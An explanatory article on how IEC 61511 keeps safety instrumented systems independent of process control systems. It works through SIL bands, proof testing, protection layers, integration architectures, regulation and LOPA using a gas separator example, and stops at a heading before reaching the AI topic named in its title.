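# Independence of safety instrumented systems from process control, and what it implies for AI controllers

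## What are the control system and the safety system of a process plant?

Process plants, such as oil refineries, chemical works, gas platforms and paper mills, make their products by moving fluids through pipes and vessels. The fluids are often hot, pressurized, flammable or toxic. Plants that handle dangerous materials usually have two automatic systems. The basic process control system (BPCS) keeps pressures, temperatures, flows and levels where the operators want them. The safety instrumented system (SIS) rarely acts, but shuts down all or part of the process when a measurement crosses a limit. IEC 61511, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets out how companies should design, test and run the safety system, and how independent it must be of the control system.

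### A separator with two pressure loops

A gas-liquid separator is a closed steel vessel. A mixture of gas and liquid flows in from wells, the liquid settles to the bottom, and the gas leaves at the top. Suppose the operators want to keep the vessel at 40 bar, and its design pressure, the most it should ever have to hold, is 55 bar. If more flows in than the outlets carry away, the pressure rises, and the vessel could burst and release a cloud of flammable gas.

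The control loop has three parts. A pressure transmitter, PT-101, measures the pressure and sends the reading as an electrical signal. A controller, PIC-101, compares the reading with the set point of 40 bar and calculates how far to move a valve. The valve, PV-101, sits on the inlet pipe and opens or closes a little. PT-101 then measures the new pressure, and the cycle repeats for as long as the plant runs.

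The safety function has its own transmitter (PT-102), logic solver (USC-102) and shutdown valve (UV-102), which is on the same inlet pipe. A logic solver is the relay circuit or computer that turns readings into a yes-or-no command. This one closes UV-102 completely at 50 bar and holds it closed until a person resets it. The tags and the split come from a drawing in Kenexis's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a set of training slides; the separator's pressures are illustrative.

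IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the first part of the standard's second edition, defines the BPCS as a system that takes in signals from the process, equipment and operators and produces outputs that make the plant run as intended, but performs no safety instrumented function (SIF). A SIF is one specific protective action with a stated reliability, such as closing UV-102 at 50 bar. The SIS is all the equipment that carries out one or more SIFs: sensors, logic solver and final elements, which are the valves, breakers or motors that act physically on the process. A controller that performs a SIF is therefore part of a SIS, whatever its maker calls it.

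One SIS can carry many SIFs. The Kenexis slides include a separator that drains into a storage tank at atmospheric pressure. If the separator runs out of liquid, high-pressure gas can flow into the tank, which is too weak to hold it, so a low-level reading from a dedicated transmitter closes a shutdown valve on the drain line. A SIF for a distillation column cuts off the fuel gas to the reboiler, the heater at the column's base, when the pressure gets too high. Three transmitters measure that pressure and any two of them can trigger the shutdown, so a single faulty reading can't cause a shutdown or prevent one.

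*Evolutionary Themes from ISA 84 to ISA 61511* (Roche and Summers, 2018) notes that companies typically design, implement and manage the basic process control system less rigorously than the safety instrumented system. This is sensible when the control system is only used for production, but it matters a good deal when somebody wants to rely on that system for safety.

### Demands, trips and safety integrity levels

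Suppose PT-101 sticks at 35 bar. PIC-101 receives a reading below the set point and opens PV-101 further. The real pressure climbs while the control-room screen still shows 35. At 50 bar, the signal from PT-102 crosses its limit and USC-102 closes UV-102. Engineers call an automatic shutdown like this a trip, and a trip without a real hazard a spurious trip. An event that requires the safety system to act is a demand, and the stuck transmitter is the initiating cause. Here the control system created the hazard that the safety system had to protect the vessel from, which is a common pattern. Kenexis gives one failure in ten years as typical for a control loop.

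A trip takes the process to its safe state, in which the hazard is gone or contained. For the separator, this means the inlet is closed and the pressure has stopped rising. Switching off the controller doesn't necessarily achieve this, because PV-101 might stay half open when PIC-101 is off. Some processes have no safe state in which everything is off. The 2003 edition of the standard, which India reissued unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009), notes that a safe state may last only while the process is continuously controlled, and that a plant may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before the final one.

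The measure of a SIF that acts only now and then is its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when it has to act. The accident rate is the rate of demands multiplied by the PFD. With one demand in ten years and a PFD of 0.01, the separator would burst about once in a thousand years if nothing else stood in the way. The inverse of the PFD is the risk reduction factor, here 100. The standard sorts both into four bands, the safety integrity levels (SIL), each ten times stricter than the last:

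| Level | PFD (occasional demands) | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |

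The last column is needed because a probability of failure per demand makes little sense for equipment in continuous use. *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004) explains the difference using a car. Air bags have to work perhaps once in the car's life, so the relevant measure is the probability that they fail on that occasion. Steering is measured by how often it fails, because it is in use all the time and any failure can cause an accident at once. The dividing line is roughly one demand a year. Nearly all the SIFs that matter for the separator are rarely needed, like air bags.

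High SILs are rare. Of 300 functions that Foord and colleagues list for a fairly typical offshore gas platform, 281 needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2. They treat a requirement for SIL 3 or SIL 4 as a reason to reconsider the process design.

### Why safety systems need proof tests

A control system is always working, so most of its faults show within minutes or hours. If PV-101 seizes, the pressure drifts from 40 bar and an operator sees it. UV-102, by contrast, may stand open for years. If its stem corrodes in place, the flow, the pressure and the screens don't change, and the first visible sign could be the valve failing to close on demand.

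IEC distinguishes faults that are evident when they occur from faults that stay hidden until a diagnostic, a test or an inspection finds them. To find hidden faults, plants rely on the proof test, a periodic test of the whole function. A technician feeds PT-102 a false high pressure, checks that USC-102 responds and watches whether UV-102 closes fully. If something has failed, the plant repairs it and the test interval starts again.

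The PFD depends on the interval between tests. If λ is the rate of hidden dangerous failures and T is the time between tests, the chance that the function fails during one interval is about λT. A failure is equally likely at any point in the interval, so on average it goes undiscovered for half the interval. The function is therefore unavailable for a fraction λT/2 of the time, which is its average PFD, provided that λT is small.

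If a shutdown function fails in this way once in 40 years on average and is tested every year, its PFD is 1/80, or 0.0125, which falls in SIL 1. With a test every three months, the PFD is about 0.003, which is SIL 2. After ten years without a test, the same hardware has a PFD above 0.1, which is outside the SIL bands. Foord and colleagues advise testing at least twice as often as demands arrive, and preferably five times as often or more. They also say that transmitters and, above all, shutdown valves need regular tests because they tend to determine what a plant can achieve.

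Regular use can serve as testing. In an example from the same paper, a function fails once in 50 years and is needed every two weeks. For a second hazard that arises only once in ten years, those fortnightly demands act as tests, and the PFD is 0.0004, in the SIL 3 band. Normal operation tests the control system continuously in the same way, but only the parts in use. An alarm or emergency routine in the BPCS that nobody has triggered for years can have failed undetected, like a seized shutdown valve.

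The formula covers only random hardware failures. Wrong specifications and software errors cause systematic failures, which recur whenever the same conditions do. The 2003 text from the Bureau of Indian Standards states that these usually cannot be quantified. If an engineer specified the trip at 60 bar for a vessel that can hold only 55, a technician testing against that specification would pass the function every year.

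### Fail-safe design

Designers can also make faults evident by having them trip the plant. A spring pushes UV-102 shut, and a piston driven by compressed air holds it open. A small electrical valve, the solenoid valve, admits air to the piston only while the logic solver, USC-102, supplies current. To trip the plant, USC-102 stops the current, so the air escapes and the spring closes UV-102. A cut cable, a blown fuse, a dead power supply or a lost air line has the same effect. This is fail-safe design, in which loss of power or signal causes a trip.

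The same principle works for the other parts. A transmitter's normal signal range usually starts well above zero, so that a broken wire looks different from a low pressure, and designers can set the logic solver to trip when the signal is missing. For programmable equipment, the standard describes a watchdog, a device that the software has to reset at regular intervals. If the program hangs and stops resetting it, the watchdog cuts the current to the outputs and the valve closes.

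Fail-safe design makes many hidden failures visible, but it also causes spurious trips. Each trip reduces production, and repeated trips give staff a motive to bypass the function, that is, to disable it temporarily on purpose. Fail-safe design does not cover every failure. A spring cannot move a valve whose stem has seized, and a transmitter whose connecting pipe has plugged keeps sending a normal-looking signal for the wrong pressure. Which valve position is safe also depends on the process. For example, a cooling-water valve on a reactor that makes its own heat should normally fail open.

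### The order of the layers

According to the standard, safety is usually best achieved by the design of the process itself. For example, a separator strong enough for the highest pressure its wells could deliver would need no pressure trip. Where such a design is impractical, plants add protection layers, which the 2003 edition defines as "any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation".

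In the separator, the layers act in turn as the pressure rises. PIC-101 holds 40 bar. An alarm at 45 bar prompts an operator to act, for instance by throttling the wells. For this to count as a layer, Kenexis asks for an alarm that sounds where somebody is always present, a trained response and about 20 minutes before the danger arrives. At 50 bar the SIS closes UV-102. At 55 bar the pressure overcomes the spring holding a relief valve shut, and the gas goes to a flare. The relief valve needs no transmitter, program or electrical supply. If the vessel leaks anyway, a low wall around it, called a bund or dike, catches the liquid but does little about the gas. After this come evacuation and the emergency services. The standard's diagram of these layers does not rank them, and many plants lack one or more.

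The stuck transmitter can easily disable a protection layer. Plants commonly produce their alarms inside the BPCS, and if the 45 bar alarm takes its reading from PT-101, it won't sound while that instrument reads 35 bar, so the operator won't get the 20 minutes.

### Where the standards came from

Relays, which are electrically operated switches, have been used for safety for almost a century, according to ISA, the International Society of Automation. A relay trip has no software. When a pressure switch opens, the relay drops out and the valve closes. In the 1970s vendors developed solid-state versions, and plants began to give some safety work to general-purpose programmable logic controllers, the rugged computers that run factory machinery. Versions built for safety followed in the early 1980s, before the industry had agreed on how reliable such a system should be or how to calculate its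 reliability. The UK's Health and Safety Executive issued guidelines on programmable electronics in 1987, ISA published a US standard for the process industries in 1996, and the IEC published the general standard IEC 61508 in 1998, according to *Functional safety* (2016), a conference paper from Melbourne. IEC 61508 is chiefly for the makers of safety equipment. IEC 61511 adapts it for the companies that design, assemble and use safety systems in process plants. IEC 61511 appeared in 2003, and ISA adopted it for the US a year later with one added sentence. The second edition, published in 2016, tightened the wording on how much protection a plant may credit to its BPCS and added a security risk assessment. The US version is ISA's *Functional Safety* (2018), or ANSI/ISA-61511-1-2018, which is identical to the IEC text with its 2017 amendment.

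One set of equipment could do both the control job and the safety job. PIC-101 already receives the pressure measurement and moves PV-101, a valve on the inlet pipe. With a few more lines of code, it could also close PV-101 at 50 bar, and the plant would not need a separate transmitter, logic solver and valve, or their proof tests. Because PV-101 moves all day, staff would also know whether it had seized. What goes wrong if one system does both jobs?

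## What does IEC 61511 require to be separate, and how far may the two be joined?

If PIC-101 handled both control and shutdown, a single fault could create the hazard and remove the protection against it. If PT-101 stuck at 35 bar, the controller would not correct a rise in pressure, and the added shutdown code would not run when the real pressure passed 50 bar. If PV-101 seized, the controller could neither throttle the inlet nor close it.

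IEC 61511 is meant to prevent this, but it doesn't ban a combined system outright. A company may build and manage its whole control system as a safety system if it accepts all the standard's requirements for one. Hardly any company does this, and Ed Marszal, president of the consultancy Kenexis and a contributor to ISA's committee on safety systems since 1994, thinks there is virtually never a reason to, since staff would need formal approval and paperwork for every changed set point. Most of the rules on separation therefore cover the ordinary case, in which the company leaves its BPCS outside the standard.

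### Requirements, notes and guidance

IEC standards use "shall" for requirements, which a company must meet to claim that it follows the standard. Notes under a clause explain it or give examples, and all of Part 2 of IEC 61511 is guidance. The difference matters because some rules with large practical effects, such as the one on standby controllers, appear only in notes.

The table gives the main clauses of the 2016 edition and what changed from 2003. Marszal reads many of them in a Kenexis podcast, and *BPCS Requirements*, an unofficial set of extracts on Scribd, matches his readings where they overlap. The 2003 wording is in the text from the Bureau of Indian Standards. The 2017 amendment did not renumber these clauses, according to the contents list of the IEC's consolidated edition.

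| Clause (2016) | Rule | Force | In the 2003 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2.3 | A BPCS performs no SIF | Definition | A BPCS performed no SIF with a claimed SIL of 1 or more |
| 8.2.2 | A company may not assume that a BPCS fails dangerously, and so starts an accident sequence, less than 0.00001 times an hour | Shall | Same limit |
| 9.3.2 | A BPCS protection layer earns a risk reduction factor of 10 at most | Shall | Below 10 |
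| 9.3.3 | For a higher claim, the BPCS has to meet the standard | Shall | Same in substance |
| 9.3.4 | One BPCS layer counts if a BPCS failure starts the sequence, and two count if something else does | Shall | No limit on the number |
| 9.3.5 | These layers have to be independent of the cause and of each other, as far as the claimed credit requires | Shall (standby controllers: note) | No such clause |
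| 9.4 | Companies assess common-cause failure among the layers and between the layers and the BPCS | Shall | Nearly the same, as clause 9.5 |
| 11.2.2 | Anything in the SIS that can harm a SIF has to meet the rules for the highest SIL it can affect | Shall | Same in substance |
| 11.2.4 | The SIS has to be separate from the BPCS, as far as its integrity requires | Shall, unless the BPCS itself meets the standard | The duty to be separate fell on the BPCS |
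| 11.2.10 | The two may not share a device whose failure can both cause a demand and disable the SIF, unless an analysis finds the risk acceptable | Shall not | The ban covered any shared device whose failure caused a demand |

Under the 2003 definition, a control system could in principle perform a SIF, provided that nobody claimed SIL 1 or more for it. IEC closed this gap in 2016 by removing the words about a claimed SIL. According to the notes, the BPCS includes every device needed to run the process as intended, and it typically handles monitoring and alarms too. The separator's BPCS therefore includes PT-101 and PV-101 as well as PIC-101, and also the 45 bar alarm if the control system generates it.

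### What the control system may claim as a protection layer

A rate of 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour is about one in 11 years. Even a plant with good records can't assume that a control loop that doesn't follow the standard will cause a demand only once a century. The guidance in Part 2 explains that without the standard's methods and management system, nobody can be confident that systematic failures are rare enough to justify a lower rate.

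The control system can also perform protective functions, but a plant can claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for this protection, which is where SIL 1 begins. According to the guidance, as reproduced on Scribd, the plant should justify the claim from reliability analysis or past experience and write a specification for the function. It should also control who can change the function, check it after BPCS changes that could affect it, and require approval before anyone bypasses it, including by putting it in manual. Marszal says plants have been inconsistent in documenting such functions. In January 2025 his committee was discussing a further US standard, ISA-84.91.03, that would set rules for documenting and testing every instrumented layer a plant takes credit for, including those outside the SIS.

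His main example of a BPCS layer comes from a fired heater, in which burning gas heats a liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst into the fire. In a refinery hydrocracker, they may hold hydrogen, hydrocarbons and toxic hydrogen sulfide at more than 70 bar. Nearly every heater has a SIF that cuts off the fuel when the flow is low. But after a trip, staff have to purge the firebox and relight the burners, and other units may also have to restart. To avoid this, some companies delay the trip, since the tubes can usually survive for some time without flow, and program the BPCS to turn the burners down to a minimum flame first. An alarm on tube temperature, also in the BPCS, prompts the operator to act.

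If the flow control loop fails, the initiating cause, the minimum-flame function and the alarm are all in the BPCS, so clause 9.3.4 allows credit for only one layer. In practice, this would have to be the alarm, because the minimum-flame function usually reads the same flow transmitter as the failed loop. If the cause is instead a pump that stops, and the pump has an ordinary on-off switch in the field, the plant can claim both layers and a combined factor of 100.

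The same rule applies to the separator. When PIC-101's loop causes the high pressure, the plant can take credit for the 45 bar alarm only if the alarm has its own transmitter.

Marszal says that strict independence would allow only one item per accident sequence to pass through the BPCS, and that the committee thought this too restrictive. He has defended the limit of two since the 1990s using fault trees, which are diagrams that combine the failures leading to an accident. In his calculations, two BPCS layers that share only a processor can reduce risk by a factor of 100, but not 1,000.

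Clause 9.3.5 leaves open how independent two functions in one control system have to be. A note lists things to consider, including processors, input and output modules, networks, engineering tools, operator displays and bypass tools. Marszal's rule of thumb is to use separate measuring instruments, input cards, output cards and output devices, and to share only the processor. The guidance in Part 2 is stricter when the hazard starts with a control loop failing. In its example, a flow loop fails, and the pressure function that protects the plant by opening a vent valve has its own transmitter, logic solver and valve.

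The two positions differ on the case where a processor freezes and its outputs hold their last values. This would disable the control loop and any protective function running on that processor at once. In Marszal's favor, a loop can also fail because of sensors, valves or operator errors. But where the control system itself is the cause, the guidance's version is easier to defend, because it removes the one part whose failure would certainly disable both functions.

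### Why a standby controller is not a second layer

Large control systems often have two controllers, a primary that runs the process and a hot backup that is ready to take over. A note to clause 9.3.5 states that the backup isn't independent of the primary. The two share the backplane (the board that connects the modules), firmware, diagnostics and the mechanism that transfers control.

Marszal is blunter and tells plants to ignore vendors who call a hot-standby pair redundant. The standby takes over only if the system detects that the primary has failed, so if the diagnostics miss the failure, the faulty controller stays in charge. In the safety logic solvers he has in mind, every processor does all the work all the time, and the system compares the results before it sends a command. He doesn't think this is realistic for ordinary control loops, which calculate a continuously varying output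 on each cycle instead of a simple yes or no that processors could vote on. A hot standby keeps the plant running for more of the year but adds no safety credit.

### Failures that reach several layers at once

Layers with no parts in common can still fail together. Clause 9.4 requires companies to assess this risk, considering how independent, different and far apart the layers are, and what could disable several of them. Marszal gives the example of two flow transmitters, one for control and one for an alarm, with separate openings in the same pipe that the same fluid can plug. A note to the clause extends the point to mechanical layers, because whatever plugs a relief valve may also plug the SIS sensors.

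The guidance says that using transmitters from two makers may be of limited value if both connect to the process in the same way. It also recognizes that identical equipment can reduce maintenance errors, because technicians work with one familiar type. It accepts identical but separate equipment for SIL 1 and SIL 2 functions, as long as the company considers the common causes of failure and makes them less likely. For SIL 3 and SIL 4, it warns that common causes may account for most of the total chance of failure.

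When a team first studies the hazards of a new plant, the protection layers may not have been designed yet, so nobody can tell what they will share. The standard therefore tells companies to reassess this later. Marszal describes a common practice in which a smaller group of instrument specialists rechecks every credited layer after the main risk study. Among other things, they should look for a switch that bypasses several devices at once.

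These assessments can be qualitative unless a hazard requires a risk reduction factor above 10,000 from the plant's instrumented systems, whether from one SIS, several, or a SIS together with a BPCS layer. In that case, the 2016 edition requires the company to reconsider the process first. The company might, for example, keep a smaller amount of hazardous material or install a safeguard that uses no instruments. If the need remains, the company must do a quantitative analysis that includes the dependencies between the systems.

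### How separate the safety system has to be

Clause 11.2.4 requires designers to make the SIS separate from and independent of the process control system, but only as far as the SIS needs this to keep its safety integrity. Marszal calls this qualification "backpedaling". It means the clause sets a result to achieve and leaves the method to the designer, although the first half sounds like a demand for two unconnected systems.

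Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems* describes a strict interpretation, in which the two systems have different transmitters, logic solvers and final elements, made by different manufacturers and programmed by different people. The clause doesn't require this much. Under the guidance, the two systems need not even be physically separate, provided that neither a failure of the BPCS nor work on it can dangerously affect the SIS. Where this depends on staff following a procedure, the SIS designer should specify the procedure.

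The SIS can also contain control and monitoring functions. Shutdown valves often have switches that report whether the valve has closed, and designers commonly wire these to the SIS logic solver, which raises an alarm when the valve's position doesn't match the command. Clause 11.2.2 allows this alarm, which isn't part of any SIF, but if a fault in its wiring or code could stop a SIL 2 function from working, the wiring and code must meet the requirements for SIL 2. Designers usually avoid this requirement by keeping the alarm's wiring and logic separate from the function's.

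Clause 11.2.10 covers shared devices, and its 2016 revision narrowed the cases that need a risk analysis. If the separator's designers leave out UV-102 and have the safety logic solver close PV-101 instead, a PV-101 that seizes open both causes the high pressure and prevents the trip. Both editions prohibit this arrangement unless an analysis has shown that the overall risk is acceptable. If the designers keep UV-102 and have the logic solver close PV-101 as well, a seized PV-101 can still cause a demand, but UV-102 can stop the flow on its own. On its wording, the 2003 edition required an analysis here too, because the failure of a shared device caused a demand. The 2016 edition requires one only if the same failure can also disable the SIF.

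Sharing in the other direction is less of a problem. A note to clause 11.2.4 allows the BPCS to use SIS devices if the company can show that a BPCS failure won't compromise the SIF. For instance, PT-102 could send its reading to the control-room screens as long as a short circuit in the screens' wiring couldn't corrupt the signal going to USC-102. Marszal regards these clauses as a starting point and thinks anyone who wants to share a device should prove the case numerically with a fault tree.

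### Wires, power, screens and people

The guidance in Part 2 lists four places where plants generally separate the two systems: sensors, final elements, logic solvers and wiring. The systems can also be joined in less visible ways.

Power is one of these. If a fail-safe valve such as UV-102 shares a supply with the control system, losing that supply closes the valve, so the main consequence is a spurious trip. But a fire-water pump has to start on demand, and the same power failure could disable both the pump and the control system. For equipment that doesn't go to its safe state when the power fails, the 2003 edition requires a backup such as a battery, and a way to detect lost power and broken circuits.

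Data links between the systems mostly carry information to the BPCS so that operators can see what the SIS is doing, but bypass and reset commands routinely travel the other way. A false bypass command disables a SIF without any visible effect on the process. The standard therefore requires some means of confirming that the SIS has received the correct information, and a note suggests restricting which SIS variables the BPCS can write to.

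Operators often see the SIS only through the control system's screens. In that case, designers must allow for credible failures of those screens, and a note suggests planning for an orderly shutdown if every display fails. Unless the plant's specification makes an exception, the Bureau of Indian Standards text also requires a manual way to operate the final elements without the logic solver, such as an emergency stop button. An operator could then close UV-102 even if USC-102 had crashed.

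Human error can also affect both systems at once. If one technician calibrates PT-101 and PT-102 with the same faulty test gauge, both instruments will be wrong by the same amount. The guidance counts human error among the sources of common cause failure. It also mentions that separate systems allow different staff to maintain them, an arrangement many plants already use.

### Four ways to connect the two systems

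The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry group for companies buying such systems, concentrates on the logic solvers and sorts their arrangements into four types:

| Type | Logic solvers | Connection | Engineering workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-gapped | Separate, often from different suppliers | None | Separate |
| Interfaced | Separate | A simple data link | Separate |
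| Integrated | Separate, sometimes with more hardware in common | A common network | Often shared |
| Common | One for both jobs, in some products with separate processors inside | Shared | Usually shared |

In an air-gapped design, the separator's USC-102 has no link to PIC-101, and operators need a separate panel to see its status. An interfaced design adds a cable between the two that carries readings and status signals. In an integrated design, both are on the same network, and engineers may write and load the programs for both from one computer, called an engineering workstation. In a common design, a single logic solver runs both the 40 bar control loop and the 50 bar trip, though it may have separate input and output cards for each.

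The Association called the air gap a legacy concept and said that integrated systems were increasingly prevalent but common systems were still few. ABB Review's *Integrated but separate* describes one common system, ABB's 800xA HI, in which the safety system shares a processing unit and other components with the control system. According to the Association, products of all four types come with a third-party certificate for IEC 61508.

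### The case for joining them and the case against

If one supplier provides both systems, a plant needs only one set of tools, one stock of spare parts and one training course. With two suppliers, an engineer has to match each value that one system sends to the right place in the other, and a mistake can show operators the wrong status for a valve. The Association notes that some common systems have better diagnostics, so they may also find more of their own faults.

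Duran and Johnson, writing for ABB in *Providing independent layers of protection with integrated safety systems*, argue that a system that handles both control and safety can still provide a completely independent layer of protection. To support this claim, makers can use different hardware and software within one product and keep the control and safety processors apart. They also use a technique called the black channel, in which each safety message carries its own checks, so the receiver can detect a lost or corrupted message without relying on the network that carried it.

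Creef takes the opposite view in *Diversity and Independence with Regard to BPCS and SIS Systems*. He regards the integrated system as one of too many compromises that engineers make to ease implementation, to save money, or because they believe communications might be easier. Creef works for HIMA, which makes safety systems, while ABB sells integrated systems. Each company's engineers recommend something close to what their employer sells, so neither paper is strong evidence by itself.

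The Association's guidance is more useful because it checks the arrangements against the reasons for separation in Part 2 of the standard. One reason is to limit common-cause failures. Products from different vendors and design teams give some assurance against these failures without special effort, whereas a single vendor has to design differences into its products and have a third party certify them. An integrated system can still have its two controllers in different rooms, so that one fire or overheated cabinet is less likely to damage both.

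A second reason for separation is to let staff change the BPCS freely, which they do far more often than they change the SIS. Integrated systems allow this fairly well, since staff can label and lock the safety hardware, and access controls on a shared workstation can prevent accidental changes to the safety program. The Association finds independence harder to demonstrate in a common system, where both programs may run on the same processor.

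A certificate covers the product as it leaves the factory, but not the engineering and maintenance done at the plant. If both systems come from one supplier and use the same tools, the same team may design, test and modify both, and could make the same mistake in each. The Association recommends separate documents and test procedures, and preferably separate design teams, for the life of the plant. These precautions reduce the savings expected from integration.

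Security also gets harder as the systems become more closely connected. An integrated SIS can have its own firewalled network zone, but a common system puts control and safety in the same zone. A shared workstation is awkward in either case because it needs access to both. In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders got into safety controllers through an engineering workstation. ARC's *Functional Safety: Separation or Integration* cites IEC 62443, the main industrial cybersecurity standard, as another source of the demand for separation, including separate management responsibilities.

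GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, a summary of a book chapter that refers to the 2004 US standard, says the analysis needed to justify a combined design can be extensive and usually leads to complete separation. Together with the Association's findings, this suggests that an integrated system with separate logic solvers can meet clause 11.2.4 if the plant tightly controls who can change the safety program and from which computer. A common system needs the same controls, as well as a convincing argument about what happens inside the shared logic solver.

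### What the law requires

IEC 61511 has no legal force of its own. The IEC describes its publications as recommendations for international use, and national regulations take precedence over the standard. It matters in law because regulators treat it as evidence of good practice.

In the United States, the main rule is 29 CFR 1910.119, the process safety management standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It covers sites that hold more than set quantities of dangerous chemicals. The rule predates the standards for safety instrumented systems (AIChE, 2022), so it doesn't name one. Instead, it requires employers to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". In a 2000 letter to ISA, OSHA accepted ISA's 1996 standard as one such practice, though not the only one. An employer can follow a different practice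 but has to be ready to defend it.

The OSHA rule requires employers to determine and document that older equipment built to codes no longer in general use is designed, maintained, inspected, tested and operated safely. In 2004, ISA added a sentence to the US version of IEC 61511 that made almost the same allowance for existing safety systems. ISA dropped that sentence in 2018, when it adopted the IEC text unchanged, but the OSHA rule still applies.

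The European Union's Seveso III directive of 2012 requires operators of sites with large quantities of dangerous substances to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. Operators of higher-risk sites must also submit a safety report showing that their installations are adequately safe and reliable. The directive doesn't name IEC 61511. Europe's electrical standards body approved the standard's 2016 text without modification, and its members had until April 2020 to withdraw conflicting national standards (CENELEC, 2017). This gave Europe a single reference text without obliging any plant to follow it.

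Britain applies the same duties through its Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH). The Health and Safety Executive's *Discipline guidance* tells the inspectors who assess safety reports to look for the measures in BS IEC 61511 "or equivalent standard", which in certain cases can be a company's own. An operator that departs from IEC 61511 has to persuade the inspector that its alternative is as good. The safety report also has to set out the site's policy on functional safety and show a direct link between each SIS and the hazard it protects against.

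The text of IEC 61511 may change. The committee undertook to leave the second edition unchanged until a stability date published on the IEC website, when it would confirm, withdraw, replace or amend it. Any third edition would have to come through that review. A companion report that CENELEC approved in 2020, IEC/TR 61511-4, covers the changes between the first and second editions (CENELEC, 2020).

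IEC 61511 doesn't specify which SIL a given hazard needs, or which of the designers, suppliers and owners is responsible for each task. It also sets no figure for tolerable risk, so a company that wants its control and safety systems to share a valve has to calculate the risk and decide whether it is low enough, subject to what its regulator will accept.

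## How much risk does a shared part add?

A company that wants one transmitter to serve both the control loop and the trip must estimate how much risk this adds. The usual starting point is layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the frequency of an initiating cause by the probability that each protection layer fails. It is harder to judge whether the layers are separate enough for the multiplication to be valid, and with a shared transmitter they usually aren't.

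### Where the method came from

Several chemical companies independently developed forms of LOPA in the 1990s. After a conference in October 1997, a committee of the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, wrote the LOPA textbook published in 2001. William Bridges and Arthur Dowell were its principal authors. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) think it likely that engineers have since carried out several million of these analyses.

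Some of the originators wanted the method to show that a plant's existing safeguards were enough, because early standards for safety systems would have imposed a minimum SIL for a given consequence with little regard for those safeguards. Chambers (2020), of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reports in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* that some companies wanted a quick screening tool so that fewer scenarios would need a full quantitative risk assessment.

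IEC 61511 doesn't require LOPA. Part 3 of the standard (IEC, 2016) describes it in two annexes, alongside several other ways of choosing a SIL, all as guidance.

### The steps, worked on the separator

An analyst starts with one scenario that links a single cause to a single consequence. In the separator scenario, the pressure control loop fails, PV-101 opens too far, the vessel ruptures and the gas kills a nearby operator.

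The example assumes that the wells can deliver enough pressure to rupture the separator. Manufacturers test pressure vessels with water at 130% to 150% of the relief valve's set pressure, and Bridges and colleagues would not expect a catastrophic rupture until the pressure reached 300% or 400% of the vessel's rated maximum. For a well-maintained separator rated at 55 bar, that means 165 to 220 bar. If the wells can't deliver that much, the realistic consequence is a leak.

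Next the analyst estimates how often the cause occurs. Kenexis' training slides, *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) Participant Training*, give one failure in ten years for both a pump and a control loop, and one error a year for a task that people do daily. The company then decides how often it would tolerate the accident. The slides use once in 100,000 years for an accident that kills one person and once in a million years for one that kills several.

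A safeguard has to pass four tests before it earns any credit:

- It is specific: its designers intended it to prevent this accident. A gas detector beside the separator fails this test, because it only responds once the gas is out.
- It is independent of the initiating cause and of every other layer in the scenario.
- It is dependable enough to cut the risk at least tenfold.
- It is auditable, so somebody can check from tests and records that it still works.

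Training and preventive maintenance don't count as layers. They already have their effect in the failure rates of the equipment and the people.

The analyst multiplies the frequency of the cause by the PFD of every layer that passes, and compares the product with the tolerable frequency. If the product is too high, a SIF has to reduce it by a factor equal to the ratio between the two.

| Item | Value |
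|---|---|
| Control loop fails | 0.1 a year |
| 45 bar alarm in the control system | No credit |
| Relief valve, PFD | 0.01 |
| Accidents without the SIS | 0.001 a year |
| Tolerable frequency, one death | 0.00001 a year |
| Gap | 100, so SIL 2 |
| Trip at 50 bar, PFD | 0.01 |
| Accidents with the SIS | 0.00001 a year |

The separator meets its target with no margin. If the accident could kill several people, the tolerable frequency would be ten times lower, the gap would be 1,000 and the trip would need SIL 3. Some companies count credits instead of calculating probabilities, with one credit for each factor of ten of risk reduction. The separator needs four credits, and the relief valve and the trip supply two each.

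One scenario seldom covers the whole risk. Chambers usually finds three to five credible causes for the same accident. In his example, a fuel tank receives 50 deliveries a year, and staff open the valves to the wrong tank once in 200 deliveries. That mistake alone causes 0.25 demands a year. Many analysts treat each cause separately and design for the worst one. Suppose a blocked gas outlet and a surge from the wells each threaten the separator once in ten years, as the control loop does. Each scenario meets the company's target when studied alone, but together they burst the vessel three times as often as the target allows.

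### Why the failed system's alarm earns no credit

The 45 bar alarm gets no credit in the table because it takes its reading from PT-101, which may be the instrument that failed.

An analyst who gave the alarm a factor of ten anyway would calculate a gap of 10 and specify a SIL 1 trip. With a PFD of 0.1 for the trip, the vessel would burst about once in 10,000 years, ten times the target rate, but the analyst's calculation would show the plant meeting its target.

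The alarm still reduces risk. Suppose the transmitter causes 30% of the loop's failures, and the rest come from parts that leave the alarm working, such as a sticking valve. If the operator then responds correctly nine times in ten, the alarm and operator together fail in 37% of demands, a risk reduction factor of 2.7. LOPA gives no credit for a factor this small, because a safeguard must cut the risk at least tenfold to count.

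Chambers describes the same problem on the fuel tank. The gauge that shows the level also triggers the high-level alarm, so if the gauge sticks, the alarm doesn't sound. The designers add a separate switch at a higher level to stop the flow.

### One transmitter for both systems

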